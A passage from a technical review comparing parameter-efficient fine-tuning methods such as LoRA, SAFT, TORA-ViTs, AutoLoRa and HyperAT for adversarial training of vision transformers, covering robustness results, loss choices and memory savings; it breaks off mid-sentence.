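The scale s adds nothing that LoRA couldn't already do, because A can absorb it. The term BAt is a constant vector, so it works like a change to the layer's bias. The only other difference is that LNLoRA standardises x. In a ViT, the inputs to the query, key and value matrices and to the first MLP layer have already passed through a LayerNorm, so standardising them again probably changes them only moderately. LNLoRA therefore doesn't adjust the original LayerNorm parameters, although differences in those parameters motivated the method.

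In the reported results, FullLoRA was consistently more robust than standard LoRA but less robust than full fine-tuning. With ViT-B on CIFAR-10, FullLoRA at rank 32 reached 87.16% natural accuracy and 46.97% under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs. Standard LoRA reached 84.11% and 45.13%, and full fine-tuning 82.83% and 48.26%. FullLoRA trained 4.85 million parameters, about 5.7% as many as full fine-tuning. The robustness ranking was the same with ViT-S and Swin-B on CIFAR-10, and with ViT-B on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, Imagenette and ImageNet.

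Most of FullLoRA's gain over LoRA comes from putting modules in more places. Adding plain LoRA to the patch layer and the head raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.13 points, from 45.13% to 46.26%, and the new LayerNorm then raised it by another 0.68 points, to 46.94%. The second gain is small but larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.09 points for the full method.

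Yuan and colleagues also report that FullLoRA's weights end up closer than LoRA's to those of a fully fine-tuned model. This is weak evidence, because they calculated the distance after merging the new LayerNorm parameters into the original LayerNorms. The new parameters act only on the LoRA branch, so the merged weights aren't those of the network they tested. They also found that training only the LayerNorm parameters gave 35.64% natural accuracy and 20.97% under AutoAttack, which counts against a special role for LayerNorm.

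### SAFT trains the weights with the largest gradients

Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning (SAFT), which Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, adds no modules. It trains a small selection of the original weights in three steps:

1. Run one epoch of adversarial training and record the average size of the weight gradient for every weight θᵢ in the attention and MLP matrices, sᵢ = E[ |∂L(θ, x + δ, y)/∂θᵢ| ].
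2. Select the 5% of weights with the largest sᵢ. Set the mask mᵢ to 1 for these and to 0 for all others.
3. Fine-tune on adversarial examples with the update θ ← θ − η · m ⊙ ∇L, where η is the learning rate. Weights outside the selection keep their pretrained values.

The reason for this design is that a small share of the weights receives much of the gradient. During adversarial training of ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size. The share was also above 60% on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but it was 43.15% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The selection depended little on the attack. When Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with PGD-20, PGD-100, AutoAttack and CW-20, another 20-step attack, any two selections shared 83% to 92% of their weights.

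The table shows natural accuracy / accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, for ViT-B at ε = 8. LoRA, its variant DoRA, and LNLoRA all have rank 32.

| Method | Trainable parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.2 million | 85.04 / 41.16 | 64.14 / 22.58 | 58.82 / 14.92 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51 / 38.63 | 60.78 / 19.76 | 55.53 / 4.89 |
| LNLoRA | 4.8 million | 79.59 / 39.07 | 61.05 / 19.80 | 56.03 / 5.73 |
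| DoRA | 4.8 million | 80.16 / 40.29 | – | – |
| SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.55 / 41.61 | 62.60 / 21.80 | 54.40 / 14.34 |

SAFT is more robust than LoRA on all three datasets and about as robust as full fine-tuning. Its advantage over LoRA is largest on TinyImageNet, a set of shrunken photographs in 200 classes, where robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 6.71% for LoRA, 18.01% for SAFT and 18.64% for full fine-tuning. SAFT's natural accuracy is 1.5 to 4.4 points below that of full fine-tuning. SAFT also had higher robust accuracy than LoRA under two other training losses, TRADES and MART.

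The results are less favourable with other transformers. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found SAFT 1.1 to 2.7 points less robust than full fine-tuning for ViT-S and Swin-B, depending on the attack, although they describe the difference as about one point. SAFT's natural accuracy is almost five points lower with both models. LNLoRA hardly improved on LoRA in any of these experiments, so Yuan and colleagues' gains may not fully carry over to other training settings.

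The parameter count of 3.1 million for ViT-B is also puzzling, because 5% of the 84.9 million weights in the attention and MLP matrices would be 4.2 million. Leaving out the query, key and value matrices would lower this to 3.2 million, so the search may have covered fewer matrices than the description suggests.

Selecting only 1% of the weights gave 40.82% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and selecting 7% gave 41.68%. This is the best evidence that a very small part of the original network is enough for this task. The result comes from a single research group, and no other group has replicated it yet.

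### One learning rate for every method

Wang and colleagues trained every method with SGD and a learning rate of 0.04. This looks fair, but the same rate moves the weights by very different amounts in different methods. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix W. The first step of full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG. LoRA starts with B = 0, so its first step leaves A unchanged and sets B to −η(α/r)GAᵀ. The resulting change to W is

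ΔW = (α/r) · BA = −η · (α/r)² · GAᵀA

At rank 32, the matrix AᵀA keeps only 32 of the 768 input directions and rescales them by an amount that depends on the random starting values in A. LoRA can therefore need a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues chose a rate of 5 for LoRA and 0.1 for full fine-tuning. As in the SAFT experiments, they used SGD for 40 epochs and lowered the rate at the same two points in training, but their LoRA rate was 125 times the one used for SAFT.

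SAFT, by contrast, has the advantage of moving W almost as far as full fine-tuning does at the same learning rate, because its first step, −η · m ⊙ G, keeps the largest gradient entries at full size.

The next table shows how many points LoRA at rank 32 was behind full fine-tuning under AutoAttack in the two studies.

| Model and dataset | Yuan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
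| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 3.13 | 2.53 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 4.85 | 5.56 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 3.49 | 6.07 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 4.96 | 2.82 |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 3.65 | 10.03 |

LoRA was less robust in every case, so the shared learning rate doesn't fully explain its shortfall. But only one study found a collapse on TinyImageNet. Yuan and colleagues measured 19.79% accuracy for LoRA under PGD-20 on that dataset, compared with 23.46% for full fine-tuning. They used images of about 224 × 224 pixels, while Wang and colleagues used 64 × 64, so image size could have caused the collapse, as could the learning rate. A rank of 32 is evidently not too low for TinyImageNet in general.

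Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, that low-rank updates become inadequate as a task differs more from the pretraining data. TinyImageNet is an odd example of this because its photographs come from ImageNet, on which the models were pretrained.

The shared learning rate also affects the controls for SAFT's choice of weights. In these controls, Wang and colleagues trained other selections of 5% of ViT-B's weights on CIFAR-10 and tested the models with PGD-20.

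| How the 5% were chosen | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.32 | 11.92 |
| Largest weights | 38.32 | 22.18 |
| Largest gradients on ordinary images | 54.33 | 25.36 |
| Largest gradients on adversarial examples (SAFT) | 82.55 | 44.41 |

The differences are far too large to be noise, so the choice of weights clearly matters under these settings. But weights with large gradients also move furthest at a given learning rate. A random 5% of the weights accounts for about 5% of the total gradient size, compared with 67.7% for the 5% with the largest gradients. The randomly selected weights may have done badly partly because they hardly moved, and a higher learning rate might have helped.

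Gradients on unaltered CIFAR-10 images probably gave little information about which weights were useful. The starting model already classified 96.26% of these images correctly, so most of them probably produced very small gradients. SAFT also selected 30.94% of the weights chosen using these gradients.

### Masking and drift

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a finished model depends on the weights with the largest adversarial gradients. They set 5% of the fully fine-tuned ViT-B's parameters to zero without further training. Zeroing the parameters with the largest gradients reduced robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.48%.

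This shows that the selected weights matter, but not that they matter for robustness in particular. Natural accuracy also fell from 85.04% to 29.82%, and a network that gets most ordinary images wrong can't be robust. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these weights matter to the network's overall function. Setting a weight to zero removes both its pretrained value and any change from adversarial training, so resetting the weights to their pretrained values would be a better test of where the new robustness is.

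A second masking test, on the SAFT model, gives a similar reason for caution. Zeroing the selected weights removed 62.9% of natural accuracy and 86.0% of robust accuracy, while zeroing the largest weights removed 24.1% and 57.8%. By this measure, zeroing the largest weights affected robustness more specifically, because it reduced robust accuracy by more than twice as much as natural accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because no loss can exceed 100%, and the loss from zeroing the selected weights was already close to that limit.

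The set of weights with the largest gradients also changes during training. When Wang and colleagues recalculated it, 95.65% of the original selection was still in it after the first epoch but only 55.73% after the tenth, and the overlap then stayed about the same until the end. SAFT works well without updating its selection, but these changes make it harder to argue that robustness belongs to one fixed set of weights. Wang and colleagues did not test whether choosing the weights again during training would improve the results.

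### Does robustness need a sparse update?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the changes needed for robustness are sparse rather than low-rank. Their accuracy figures support SAFT as an alternative to LoRA but don't establish this explanation.

A sparse update can also be low-rank. Five percent of the entries of a 768 × 768 matrix would fill about 38 rows. If all the selected weights were in 38 rows, the update would have rank 38 at most, and LoRA at rank 38 could reproduce it exactly. The update could have full rank if the weights were scattered across the matrix. Some clustering in rows and columns is likely, because the gradient for one input vector x is gxᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output, and its large entries are where large entries of g and x meet. Measuring the rank of SAFT's weight changes would show how far they differ from a low-rank update.

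Wang and colleagues used LoRA only at rank 32, so we can't tell from their experiments whether a higher rank would close the gap. Yuan and colleagues varied the rank of FullLoRA for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, with the following results in percent.

| Rank | Trainable parameters | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27 million | 84.52 | 49.26 | 45.10 |
| 16 | 2.46 million | 85.93 | 50.33 | 45.82 |
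| 32 | 4.85 million | 87.12 | 51.38 | 46.94 |
| 64 | 9.62 million | 86.82 | 51.50 | 47.12 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.15 million | 82.83 | 52.85 | 48.26 |

Raising FullLoRA's rank from 8 to 32 added 1.84 points under AutoAttack, but doubling it again to 64 added only 0.18 points and left the method 1.14 points behind full fine-tuning. Either the remaining gap has another cause, or closing it takes a much higher rank. The sweep used the same learning rate for LoRA-type methods at every rank, so that rate may not have been the best one for rank 64.

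Research on language models gives some support to the idea that a much higher rank is necessary. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites experiments by Biderman and colleagues in which capturing 90% of the variance in the weight changes from full fine-tuning took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA module. With Llama-2-7B, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at ranks 16 and 64, and rank 256 closed the gap in one of two kinds of training. LoRA was also more sensitive to its learning rate. These experiments used ordinary, not adversarial, training, and some parts of a large update may not be useful.

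DoRA is the only other variant in the SAFT experiments that bears on the question. It separates the length of each column of a weight matrix from its direction, and trains both:

W′ = m · (W₀ + BA) / ‖W₀ + BA‖

Here m holds the trainable column lengths, and the division scales every column to length 1. On CIFAR-10, DoRA reached 40.29% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 38.63% for LoRA and 41.61% for SAFT, so it closed more than half of the gap between them at the same rank as LoRA. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to the low-rank limit on BA. But changing the column lengths multiplies each column of W₀ by a different factor, so W′ − W₀ can have full rank. DoRA may therefore do better than LoRA because it partly escapes the limit or because its column lengths are easier to train, and the experiment doesn't show which.

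LoRA's shortfall also depends on the test images, since it appeared on CIFAR-10 but not on three related test sets. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same classes, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 25.05% for full fine-tuning, 27.10% for LoRA and 28.20% for SAFT. LoRA was also more robust than full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage (26.79% against 25.21%), and on ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes (23.32% against 22.54%). If a low rank simply prevented LoRA from learning robustness, LoRA should have been less robust on these images too. Full fine-tuning may instead have fitted CIFAR-10 more closely, so that its robustness carries over less well to new images.

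## Can small trained modules ease the conflict between natural and robust accuracy?

Some designs with small trained modules have raised both natural and robust accuracy compared with simpler fine-tuning, but none has removed the conflict between them. These gains are hard to attribute to the modules because the designs usually also change the training loss or the number of parameters. The loss alone can change natural accuracy by many percentage points.

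### The TRADES and MART losses

Plain adversarial training computes the loss only on adversarial examples. TRADES and MART also use the model's predictions for the unaltered images.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derived TRADES by splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but an attacker can push over a decision boundary within the budget. A model with 90% natural and 50% robust accuracy has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 40%.

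A line cut into segments of length ε, with alternating classes, illustrates the conflict. A classifier that follows the segments exactly makes no natural errors, but a perturbation of up to ε can move any point across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and the same robust error.

TRADES has one term for each part of the robust error. For any number of classes, the usual form is

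L = CE(p(x), y) + λ · max over δ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the list of predicted probabilities, CE is cross-entropy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second penalises any change in the prediction under attack. A larger λ favours robustness.

The second term doesn't use the label, so if the model misclassifies x, it pulls the prediction for the adversarial example towards the same wrong answer. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, found that such images matter a great deal. They adversarially trained a small network that reached 87% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, then retrained it without perturbing some of them. Robustness fell sharply when they left the misclassified 13% unperturbed,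 but only slightly when they did the same with an equal number of correctly classified images. Their loss, MART, therefore gives extra weight to images the model gets wrong:

L = BCE(p(x + δ), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) · (1 − p_y(x))

BCE(p, y) = −log p_y − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k)

The KL term has a weight of 0.1λ if the probability of the correct class, p_y, is 0.9 for the unaltered image, and 0.8λ if it is 0.2. BCE is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the most probable wrong class. PGD finds δ by maximising ordinary cross-entropy.

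The TRADES loss uses the correct label only with unaltered images, while the MART loss uses it mainly with adversarial ones. In the original CIFAR-10 tests of MART, TRADES did not show the advantage in natural accuracy that this difference would suggest. At ε = 8, TRADES reached 82.90% natural accuracy and 50.25% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 83.07% and 55.57% for MART.

### TORA-ViTs: two adapters and a gate

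Li and Xu, in *Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy of Vision Transformers*, gave each aim its own adapter. Their design, TORA-ViTs, appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. It keeps a standard pretrained ViT-B/16 frozen and adds the following steps after the MLP of each block:

1. An accuracy adapter and a robustness adapter each transform the block's features z, giving a and r.
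2. A gate uses attention to compare z with a and with r, which gives two scores, s_A and s_R, for every pair of patches.
3. The gate turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so the accuracy adapter's weight is exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_R)).
4. The gate mixes the two adapters' outputs using these weights and adds the normalised result to z. The sum goes to the next block.

Each adapter also has its own class token and head, and the model averages the two heads' predictions.

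Li and Xu trained the model on ImageNet for nine epochs. In the first six, they alternated between training the robustness adapter on adversarial examples and the accuracy adapter on ordinary images, and updated the gate both times. They then froze the adapters and trained the gate on the weighted sum

λ · L(adversarial images) + (1 − λ) · L(unaltered images)

The table compares TORA-ViTs with simpler methods. It shows natural accuracy / accuracy under PGD-5, in percent, at ε = 1. AdapterFusion is an earlier technique for mixing several adapters.

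| Method | Total parameters | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New head only | 88.1 million | 80.2 / 15.5 | 79.0 / 16.3 |
| Single adapter | 88.3 million | 82.5 / 15.1 | 72.3 / 30.1 |
| AdapterFusion | 111.2 million | 82.2 / 22.6 | 79.5 / 55.3 |
| TORA-ViTs | 111.2 million | 84.1 / 23.3 | 80.3 / 57.5 |

With λ = 0.9, TORA-ViTs scores 8 points higher than a single adapter in natural accuracy and 27 points higher in robust accuracy. But it adds about 23 million parameters to the head-only model, compared with 0.2 million for the single adapter, and needs 46% more computation per image. AdapterFusion is a better comparison because it is the same size. TORA-ViTs beats it by 0.8 to 1.9 points in natural accuracy and 0.7 to 2.2 points in robust accuracy, so the new gate seems to improve both a little.

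Natural and robust accuracy still conflict in TORA-ViTs. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered natural accuracy by 3.8 points and increased robust accuracy by 34.2 points. It also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings, from 46.5% to 22.2%.

The trade-off looks favourable partly because ε = 1 is a small perturbation budget. Li and Xu trained with FGSM and tested with FGSM and PGD-5, so their figures aren't comparable with AutoAttack results at ε = 8.

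The two aims are also less separate than the design suggests, because each gate sends mixed features to the next block, where both adapters use them. The choice of head matters much less than λ. With λ = 0.5, the accuracy head alone reached 83.38% natural and 36.58% robust accuracy, while the robustness head alone reached 83.01% and 39.78%.

### AutoLoRa: a LoRA branch for unaltered images

*AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) separates the aims of natural and robust accuracy only during training. Xu and colleagues first examined full fine-tuning on a loss like TRADES, comparing the gradients of its natural and adversarial terms with respect to the backbone. The cosine similarity was low, so the two terms push the backbone's weights in largely unrelated directions. They argue that this makes training unstable.

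AutoLoRa sends adversarial examples through the backbone θ alone and unaltered images through the backbone with a LoRA branch BA added:

L = λ₁ · CE(p_θ₊BA(x), y) + (1 − λ₁) · CE(p_θ(x + δ), y) + λ₂ · KL(p_θ(x + δ), p_θ₊BA(x))

Predictions for unaltered images send no gradient to θ, so the first term trains only the LoRA branch and the shared head. The other two terms train the backbone. The third makes the backbone's prediction for the adversarial example resemble the branch's prediction for the unaltered image, so the branch acts as a teacher. The user discards the branch after training, leaving a single set of weights to provide both natural and robust accuracy.

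The "auto" in the name refers to its automatic settings. The weights are λ₁ = 1 − a and λ₂ = 6a, where a is the branch's natural accuracy on the training images. At 50% accuracy the weights are 0.5 and 3, and at 90% they are 0.1 and 5.4. Another rule halves the learning rate when robust accuracy on validation images stops improving.

Xu and colleagues tested AutoLoRa with two robust ResNets on six datasets, training with PGD-10 and evaluating with AutoAttack at ε = 8. Compared with full fine-tuning on the TRADES-like loss, AutoLoRa raised robust accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 1.8 points. It raised natural accuracy in 11 of them, with an average gain of 2.2 points across all 12.

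AutoLoRa compares less favourably with TWINS, a stronger earlier method. TWINS also trains the whole network, but applies the loss a second time with the normalisation statistics from pretraining. AutoLoRa was more robust in all 12 combinations, by 1.2 points on average, but had lower natural accuracy in nine of them and lost 0.5 points on average, so it mostly traded a little natural accuracy for robustness.

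In *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2024) later tested AutoLoRa on CIFAR-10 with a standard pretrained ViT-B. It reached 80.70% natural accuracy and 46.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, below both plain full adversarial fine-tuning (87.22% and 48.55%) and plain LoRA (87.87% and 47.25%). AutoLoRa also trained 87.51 million parameters, more than full fine-tuning. Lv and colleagues describe one learning-rate schedule for all their experiments, so AutoLoRa may have run without its own automatic schedule.

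### Hyper Adversarial Tuning: LoRA weights for several losses

Lv and colleagues' own method, HyperAT, combines four losses: plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART and DKL, which uses a modified form of the KL divergence. Its LoRA matrices come from a hypernetwork, a small network whose outputs are the weights of another network. Each loss, layer and position within a block has its own vector. A two-layer network combines the three relevant vectors into one vector ν, and two trainable matrices turn ν into the LoRA matrices:

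A = W_A ν and B = W_B ν

For each batch, HyperAT picks one of the four losses at random, generates the LoRA matrices for it and attacks the resulting model. It then uses that loss to update the hypernetwork and the vectors, while the pretrained weights stay frozen. After training, HyperAT averages the LoRA parameters for the four losses. A variant called HyperAT+ instead learns a weight for each loss's parameters in every layer.

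The table shows natural accuracy / accuracy under AutoAttack (%) for ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. All models were trained with PGD-10.

| Loss | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | HyperAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.22 / 48.55 | 87.87 / 47.25 | 87.11 / 49.15 |
| TRADES | 85.70 / 48.09 | 86.37 / 49.07 | 85.30 / 49.85 |
| MART | 83.45 / 47.15 | 82.44 / 47.18 | 84.76 / 49.49 |
| DKL | 85.11 / 49.21 | 83.45 / 50.40 | 83.0 / 50.21 |
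| All four, merged | – | 88.76 / 46.70 | 85.54 / 50.29 |

The merged HyperAT model is more robust than full fine-tuning with any of the four losses. It trains 18.26 million parameters, about twice as many as LoRA and a fifth as many as full fine-tuning. HyperAT+ has slightly higher natural accuracy (85.96%) and robust accuracy (50.47%).

Much of the robustness seems to come from DKL. LoRA trained with DKL alone is as robust as the merged HyperAT model, though its natural accuracy is 2.1 points lower. Lv and colleagues tried HyperAT with other combinations of losses. The five combinations that included DKL all gave at least 50.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the three without it gave at most 49.67%.

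Merging four separately trained LoRA models gave the highest natural accuracy in the table but the lowest robust accuracy, so merging alone does not help. Separately trained updates may partly cancel when averaged, which would leave the network closer to its standard pretrained state.

HyperAT did best at rank 32, with 87.83% natural accuracy and 50.51% accuracy under AutoAttack. It beat plain full fine-tuning on both measures, and it was 3.3 points more robust than plain LoRA with nearly the same natural accuracy. But by Lv and colleagues' count, HyperAT at this rank trains 27% as many parameters as the full model has, while their LoRA trains 11%. Natural accuracy also varied irregularly with rank, from 86.86% at rank 8 to 85.54% at rank 16 and 87.83% at rank 32, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

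### The effect of the loss on LoRA, SAFT and full fine-tuning

The 2026 experiments on SAFT, which trains selected weights of the original network, allow a more direct comparison of losses and fine-tuning methods. Wang and colleagues trained a standard ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with three losses. The table shows percent accuracy as natural / under PGD-20 / under AutoAttack, at ε = 8.

| Method | Plain | TRADES | MART |
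|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.04 / 43.60 / 41.16 | 86.24 / 42.88 / 41.38 | 75.91 / 48.73 / 44.73 |
| LoRA | 79.51 / 41.58 / 38.63 | 86.26 / 40.22 / 38.00 | 66.66 / 42.31 / 38.00 |
| LNLoRA | 79.59 / 41.79 / 39.07 | 86.04 / 39.47 / 37.38 | 66.47 / 42.17 / 37.31 |
| SAFT | 82.55 / 44.41 / 41.61 | 87.00 / 43.07 / 41.04 | 70.68 / 45.12 / 40.50 |

The choice of loss affected natural accuracy far more than the choice of fine-tuning method. Switching from TRADES to MART lowered natural accuracy by 19.6 points for LoRA, 16.3 for SAFT and 10.3 for full fine-tuning. With TRADES, all four methods were within a point of each other.

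The choice of parameter-efficient method affects robust accuracy more than the choice of loss. MART raised LoRA's accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.1 points compared with TRADES, while replacing LoRA with SAFT raised it by about 2.8 points under either loss. Under AutoAttack, MART gave the parameter-efficient methods no advantage. LoRA scored 38.00% with both losses, and SAFT scored half a point lower with MART than with TRADES. The identical LoRA figures could be a copying error, but LNLoRA's are almost identical too. Only full fine-tuning gained robustness under AutoAttack, by 3.4 points, in return for the lost natural accuracy.

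Wang and colleagues suggest that MART's weighting of individual images works best when all parameters can change. The results of Lv and colleagues are evidence against this as a general rule. In their experiments, LoRA with MART was as robust as full fine-tuning, and its natural accuracy was only one point lower. Lv and colleagues used a higher learning rate (0.1 instead of 0.04) and trained about twice as many LoRA parameters as Wang and colleagues. Switching LoRA from TRADES to MART lowered natural accuracy by only 3.9 points in their experiments, so the 19.6-point drop probably depends heavily on the training settings.

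### A better trade-off or a different balance?

A design improves the trade-off if it raises one accuracy without lowering the other. By this standard, SAFT improves on LoRA with all three losses, although the shared learning rate may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. Compared with full fine-tuning under TRADES, SAFT gains 0.8 points of natural accuracy and loses 0.3 points under AutoAttack, which could be a different balance between the two rather than an improvement. Changing the loss can have a larger effect than adding a module. When Wang and colleagues trained LoRA with TRADES instead of the plain loss, natural accuracy rose by 6.8 points and accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.6.

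Most of these methods have a setting that shifts the balance between natural and robust accuracy, so a single pair of accuracies is often not enough to tell whether a method improves the trade-off or just strikes a different balance. For example, AutoLoRa lets the user raise the accuracy a to a power before computing λ₁ and λ₂. Xu and colleagues found that increasing this power from 0.5 to 3 on CIFAR-100 raised natural accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by 2.5 points. Both changes are larger than AutoLoRa's average differences from TWINS.

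A fair test would train each method at several values of the setting that balances natural and robust accuracy, then compare robust accuracy under AutoAttack at equal natural accuracy. All methods would use the same pretrained model, training images, training attack, perturbation budget and number of epochs. If the claim is about the modules, they would also use the same loss. The test would tune each method's learning rate equally thoroughly, choose its checkpoint on validation images, and run it several times.

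A fair comparison also has to match the number of trained parameters. TORA-ViTs still needs to be compared with a single adapter module of about 23 million parameters, trained on the same weighted sum of natural and adversarial losses. If that module did as well as the two adapters and their gate, the gain would come from the added parameters and not from separating the two aims.

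## How much memory do the methods save in adversarial training?

Freezing most of a model's parameters reduces memory use in adversarial training by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of trained parameters. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, LoRA lowered peak memory by 6%, and SAFT, which trains selected weights of the original network, by 15%. Most of the memory held activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass keeps for the backward pass. The saving is larger with big models and small batches.

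### What takes up memory during training

Four kinds of data take up most of a graphics processor's memory during training. In the table, N is the number of parameters, ρ is the fraction of them that training changes, and k is the number of values the optimiser stores per trained parameter. B is the number of images in a batch, T is the number of tokens (patches plus the class token) per image, d is the width of the network, and L is the number of blocks. Each block stores c vectors of length d per token, where c is a constant. Each 32-bit number takes 4 bytes.

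| Part | Bytes | ViT-B, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4N | 0.32 GiB |
| Weight gradients | 4ρN | 0.32 GiB |
| Optimiser state | 4kρN | 0.32 GiB (momentum SGD) or 0.63 GiB (Adam) |
| Activations | 4cBTdL | depends on the batch |

ViT-B has 85.2 million parameters, so one copy at four bytes each takes about 0.32 GiB (1 GiB is 2³⁰ bytes). Full fine-tuning with momentum SGD stores three values per parameter: the weight, its gradient, and a running average of the gradient. These take 0.95 GiB. Adam also stores a running average of the squared gradient, which brings the total to 1.27 GiB. Freezing nearly all the parameters removes most of the gradients and running averages, which saves about 0.63 GiB with momentum SGD and 0.95 GiB with Adam.

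The actual saving can be smaller because the four parts don't all reach their full size at the same time. The backward pass frees activations as it creates weight gradients, so the gradients can reuse some of that memory. Wang and colleagues allow for a full set of temporary gradients in SAFT and count only the reduction in optimiser state as a certain saving. That reduction is at least 4kN(1 − ρ) bytes, or 0.31 GiB for ViT-B with momentum SGD and 0.61 GiB with Adam.

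The number of attack steps hardly affects peak memory. Each PGD step runs one forward and one backward pass, then frees its activations before the next step starts. Only the altered images carry over, and 128 CIFAR images take 1.6 million bytes. The repeated passes mainly add training time, although Wang and colleagues attribute the high memory use of adversarial training partly to them.

The training loss can affect memory use more. TRADES backpropagates through the predictions for both the unaltered and the altered image, so each update must store the activations for both at once, about twice as many as with the plain loss.

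### Measured peaks with ViT-B

Wang and colleagues measured peak memory for ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with a single RTX 4090 graphics card. They used momentum SGD and split each 32 × 32 pixel image into 4 × 4 patches, which gives 65 tokens including the class token. The last column of the table shows the predicted saving, calculated from the parameter counts by assuming that only the trained parameters have weight gradients and optimiser state.

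| Method | Peak memory | Measured saving | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.551 GiB | – | – |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 6.129 GiB | 0.42 GiB (6%) | 0.58 GiB |
| SAFT | 5.582 GiB | 0.97 GiB (15%) | 0.61 GiB |

The weights, their gradients and the optimiser state, each the size of the model, take up 0.95 GiB of the 6.55 GiB peak for full fine-tuning. The other 5.60 GiB, or 85%, must be activations, temporary arrays and software overhead. A method with no trainable parameters would eliminate the weight gradients and optimiser state, but this would reduce the peak by only about 10%.

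LoRA saved less memory than predicted, probably because its added branches produce activations of their own. SAFT saved 0.36 GiB more than predicted, an excess larger than a full copy of the weights. Its smaller parameter count can't explain this, so activations or temporary arrays must also have shrunk. Wang and colleagues report only total peak memory, which doesn't show where the extra saving came from.

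Other comparisons of these methods provide little data for checking these figures. Zhao and Bagchi state that parameter-efficient fine-tuning reduces memory use, but they report accuracy and training time, not memory figures. Yuan and colleagues also compare their methods without memory figures, using the number of trained parameters and training time.

### The effect of batch size and model size

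The attention and MLP matrices of a ViT block have about 12d² weights, so the whole network has about 12d²L. Dividing this by the number of stored activations gives

parameters / activations ≈ 12d²L / (cBTdL) = 12d / (cBT)

Doubling the width or halving the batch doubles the relative size of the parameters. Adding blocks doesn't change it, because the depth L cancels out.

The next table applies this to the measurements on ViT-B, treating all of the remaining 5.60 GiB as activations. It also gives estimates for ViT-H, which has 632 million parameters, a width of 1,280 and 32 blocks, assuming the same number of tokens per image. The saving is the memory for the two copies that momentum SGD no longer needs when nearly all parameters are frozen.

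| Model | Batch | Full fine-tuning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | as measured | 6.6 GiB | 0.6 GiB (10%) |
| ViT-B | a quarter | 2.4 GiB | 0.6 GiB (27%) |
| ViT-H | as measured | 32 GiB | 4.7 GiB (15%) |
| ViT-H | a quarter | 13 GiB | 4.7 GiB (35%) |

ViT-H has more than seven times as many parameters as ViT-B, but at the same batch size the relative saving rises only from 10% to 15%. Reducing the batch size increases the relative saving more. In practice, larger models are often trained with smaller batches, since 32 GiB is more than an RTX 4090 can hold and the user would have to reduce the batch size.

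The absolute saving grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Wang and colleagues calculate that SAFT with Adam would save at least 2.18 GiB for ViT-L, 4.54 GiB for ViT-H and 42.36 GiB for a model with 5.9 billion parameters. They base these figures on parameter counts and leave out activations.

Wang and colleagues call their measurement the least favourable case for SAFT, because they used a large batch and only 65 tokens per image. The large batch does reduce SAFT's memory saving, but using few tokens increases it by keeping the activations small. The usual 224 × 224 images with 16 × 16 patches give 197 tokens, about three times as many. With these images and the same batch size, the saving from freezing ViT-B would fall from 10% to about 4%.

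The saving depends on the conditions, including model and batch size. In *Time-, Memory- and Parameter-Efficient Visual Adaptation*, Mercea, Gritsenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ViT-g, which has a billion parameters, on ordinary images with a batch size of one. Full fine-tuning needed 8.71 GB and LoRA 4.86 GB, a saving of 44%. Running the model without training it took 4.01 GB, almost exactly the size of its weights. Full fine-tuning added 4.7 GB, equal to one more copy of the weights and about 0.7 GB of other data. The weight gradients and optimiser state would together have needed the space of two copies, so apparently they were not both stored in full when memory use peaked.

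### Which activations does the input gradient need?

Adversarial training needs two kinds of gradient, and they use different activations. For a linear layer y = Wx + b, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output y. The backward pass can then compute

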